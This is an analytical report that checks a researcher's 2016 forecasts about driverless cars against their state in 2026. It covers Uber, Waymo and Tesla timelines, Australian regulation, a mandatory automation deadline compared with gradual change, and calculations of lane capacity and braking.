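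In March 2016 Roberts told The Guardian that Uber was aiming for autonomous taxis within ten years. This was his reading of the company's plans, not a prediction that Uber would succeed. He himself expected a slower change, in which driverless and human-driven cars would share the roads for decades. Automation would arrive by stealth, and limits on human driving would eventually follow.

### What the companies promised

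Uber's plans were bolder than Roberts suggested. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019) quotes a Fast Company article on them. From about May 2016 Uber projected 13,000 self-driving cars by 2019, and four months later it raised the figure to more than 75,000. It expected to stop using backup drivers by 2020 and to have tens of thousands of driverless taxis in 13 large cities in 2022.

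Some of these figures became public through a lawsuit in which Waymo accused Uber of using stolen trade secrets. According to FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019*, an expert witness had submitted them in a dispute over damages. They were extrapolations, but Uber spent about US$20 million a month on the plan in 2016, according to CarsGuide. Wolf Street's *Uber’s Survival Strategy?* reported that Volvo later agreed to sell Uber "tens of thousands" of suitable cars between 2019 and 2021.

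Google and Tesla were just as hopeful. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told a TED audience that his eldest son was 11 and could get a licence in four and a half years. His team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

All three companies missed their dates. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's deadline, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla did not make its cross-country drive on time. Information Age's *Waymo wants to bring its robotaxis to Australia* (2026) reports that Musk did not confirm driverless tests in Austin until December 2025.

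Uber fell furthest short of its projections. When it prepared to sell shares in 2019, it had about 250 self-driving cars, while its boldest projection had been about 75,000. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) noted that Uber now predicted in its share prospectus a long period of "hybrid autonomy", in which it would still rely on human drivers. In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up.

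Uber's customers got driverless taxis within the ten years Roberts mentioned, but other companies supplied them. Waymo's cars began taking Uber bookings in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. In August 2026, ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026) reported autonomous operations in seven cities, with eight more planned by the end of the year. Roberts described Uber's ambition fairly, and ten years proved more realistic than the company's timetable.

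### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo is the largest American operator of driverless cars. It operates in 15 US cities, with 15 more to follow, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Between July and September, Waymo's staff still had to assist a stopped car remotely about four times for every 100 rides.

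Waymo's competitors include Tesla and Baidu. Tesla began rolling out its Cybercab, a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel, in the United States in 2026. Baidu started charging for fully driverless rides in the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022.

Waymo's overseas expansion is less advanced than some reports suggest. Information Age describes its service as already available in London and Tokyo, but Hong, writing the same day in October, treats both cities as still to come. *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026) reported in April that the London cars had specialists behind the wheel. Waymo has also given dates of 2027 for Munich and 2028 for Singapore. *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists Grab and ComfortDelGro among the existing operators in Singapore.

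Progress can also go backwards. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped its freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

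Money and politics may slow the expansion too. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though some of that loss came from its other businesses. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) blames opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions for keeping the cars out of the city.

### Pods, Teslas and Waymo in Australia

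In Middleton's paraphrase, Roberts thought the first vehicles on the Australian market were much more likely to be automated pods, like the prototype that carried people around a restricted area near Google's headquarters. The pods would run between fixed pick-up and drop-off points, much like public transport. He also suggested that setting aside areas for self-driving cars could reduce the risks of mixed traffic.

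This forecast hasn't come true so far. In 2024 the industry body HVIA reported trials on public roads and on private ones such as mine sites, but no automated vehicles available for general use. Like his pods, the American robotaxis serve limited areas, which in their case the companies set. But they go from door to door and share the streets with human drivers.

Tesla's supervised system reached Australian buyers first, in September 2025, and it fits Roberts's idea of automation arriving by stealth well. For *Driving Automation in Australia*, Miller (2026) interviewed Megan Sharkey, who had recently left the New South Wales transport department. She said Tesla had worked closely with her team to find the "grey zone" in what the law means by a driver's control. The company argued that a driver who must pay attention and touch the wheel every so often is still in control. Tesla hid nothing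 from the regulators, and the change was stealthy only because it was gradual. Cars that do most of the driving went on sale without Parliament having to decide whether it wanted driverless ones.

A car with no driver cannot enter the market that way, and Waymo's plans have stalled. The Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-207* shows that Waymo briefed federal and state officials in November 2025. The federal minister was unavailable, but an adviser offered to meet the company. The Sizzle (2026), which obtained the documents, reported that Waymo wanted to begin trials in 2026, but a spokesman said the company had no "specific plans or a timeline to share". Sharkey said in July that the national law was drafted and the remaining steps could take "six months or three years". She didn't expect New South Wales to decide before its election in March 2027. Tesla is asking for permission to hold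 a trial in 2027.

### A five-year notice or gradual change

Roberts told The Guardian that the technically easiest course would be to give five years' notice that all cars must be automated, but he thought gradual change was more likely.

A deadline is attractive because it would end mixed traffic. A car's computer would no longer have to predict whether the driver beside it was about to push in, because the two cars could exchange messages to settle which goes first. That would remove a large part of the problem, although pedestrians and cyclists would still be unpredictable.

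The deadline would be easy to meet only if suitable cars already existed. A notice given in March 2016 would have expired in 2021, when nobody could buy a car able to drive itself everywhere. Even now, Uber (2026) estimates in a white paper that 8,000 of the US cities it serves probably won't be workable for self-driving cars in the foreseeable future. Uber has a commercial interest in a network that mixes people and robots, but the robotaxi companies' choice of cities supports the same conclusion.

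Replacing the cars would also take too long. Australia has roughly 20 million registered vehicles, and Australians buy about 1.2 million new ones a year. At that rate, replacing them all would take about 17 years. A five-year deadline would force many people to scrap usable cars or give up driving, and would be hardest on those who buy second-hand.

A compulsory system would also be fragile. When a power cut put out the traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped where they were and people had to retrieve them. Human drivers could carry on. If every car in a city had the same weakness, one fault could block all the roads, even to ambulances.

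The public would also have to agree. Fifth Quadrant's *Is Australia ready for a robotaxi revolution?* reports that only 30% of Australians would feel comfortable travelling in a fully autonomous vehicle, so a government that required everyone to use one within five years would probably lose office before the deadline.

Another disadvantage of gradual change is that people keep crashing in the meantime. Tesla argues that bringing Australia's planned law forward from 2029 to 2027 would save hundreds of lives. Its estimate deserves little trust, because it relies on modelling by an industry association and passing a law doesn't by itself put safe cars on the road. But if driverless cars are safer than the drivers they replace, each year of delay does lead to some avoidable deaths.

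When change is gradual, people can also fail to make important choices about it. According to Fifth Quadrant's summary of their findings, researchers at RMIT University warn that driverless cars could increase the total distance driven, weaken public transport and fill the roads with empty vehicles. Waymo's cars in California already drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger between July and September 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

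On balance, the gradual course is both better and more likely, because it lets governments correct their mistakes. California could take Waymo off its freeways within days of an incident, and people could still drive on them. After a five-year notice ran out, there might be no human drivers left to take over.

### Do the roads need to change?

Roberts seems to have given two answers on whether roads would need to change for driverless cars. In Cosmos, he said it was central to the idea of these cars that roads "should not need to be enhanced in any way". The Guardian reported that he thought full automation would require road upgrades.

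The two statements are compatible if they concern different stages. Early on, a company has to sell a few cars that work on existing roads, because no government will rebuild a highway for one car in a thousand. Roberts seems to have had this stage in mind in Cosmos, where he added that the business case would probably collapse "if large changes to our roads were required". Once nearly every car is automated, the same upgrade would benefit nearly every road user. Roberts is not known to have drawn this distinction himself.

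The words "in any way" are still slightly too strong, because Zheng recommends changes at the early stage too, after his Queensland test. He recalls that engineers in the 1990s imagined smart roads guiding the cars, whereas today's companies try to build cars that need no help from the road. He would combine the two approaches, with clearer lane markings, more consistent signs and speed limits repeated along the road. Councils could do much of this during ordinary maintenance, and human drivers would benefit as well. So Roberts's point about large changes still holds, but small ones look worthwhile now.

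### Cars at 150 km/h, two metres apart

To show what full automation might allow, Roberts imagined cars travelling at 150 km/h only two metres apart. The calculations that follow are this report's own and assume cars 4.5 metres long.

Each car takes up 6.5 metres of lane, so about 23,000 cars an hour could pass a given point. Human drivers at 100 km/h who keep a two-second gap need about 60 metres each, which allows about 1,660 cars an hour. The imagined lane carries almost 14 times as many. Most of the gain comes from the closer spacing, because the higher speed alone would increase the flow by a factor of only 1.5.

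At 150 km/h a car covers two metres in 0.048 seconds. If two cars are travelling two metres apart at that speed and brake equally hard, the second will hit the first unless it starts braking within that time. No human can react so quickly, so the car in front would have to signal by radio that it was braking.

The cars would also have to brake equally hard. A car that slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 108.5 metres to stop from 150 km/h. If the car behind brakes 2% less hard, it needs about 2.2 metres more, which is more than the gap. Worn tyres or a patch of water could easily cause that much difference.

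Such a collision might be mild, since in the 2% case the second car is going only about 3 km/h faster than the first when they touch. It would be far worse if the first car hit a fallen load and stopped almost at once, because the cars behind would have no room to slow down. A road for this kind of traffic would need fences to keep animals out, quick detection of debris and probably gentler curves, which supports Roberts's view that full automation would require upgrades.

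The arithmetic also shows why people who still drive might face limits. The next table assumes that every car travels at 100 km/h, that human drivers keep a two-second gap and, generously, that a self-driving car can follow any vehicle at two metres.

| Share of cars with a human driver | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1,660 |
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 10% | about 8,400 |
| 0% | about 15,400 |

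Automating the first half of the cars less than doubles the capacity, whereas removing the last tenth of human drivers adds about 7,000 cars an hour. Those last drivers would therefore greatly reduce capacity for everyone else, and a government might well move them to other lanes or ban them from some motorways. Until then, Roberts's H-plate would be useful, perhaps as a radio signal, because automated cars would need to detect which cars couldn't warn them before braking.

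In late 2026, some political pressure is in the opposite direction. Australia's Transport Workers Union wants governments to reserve 95% of transport jobs for human drivers when automated vehicles first arrive, and at least 85% permanently.
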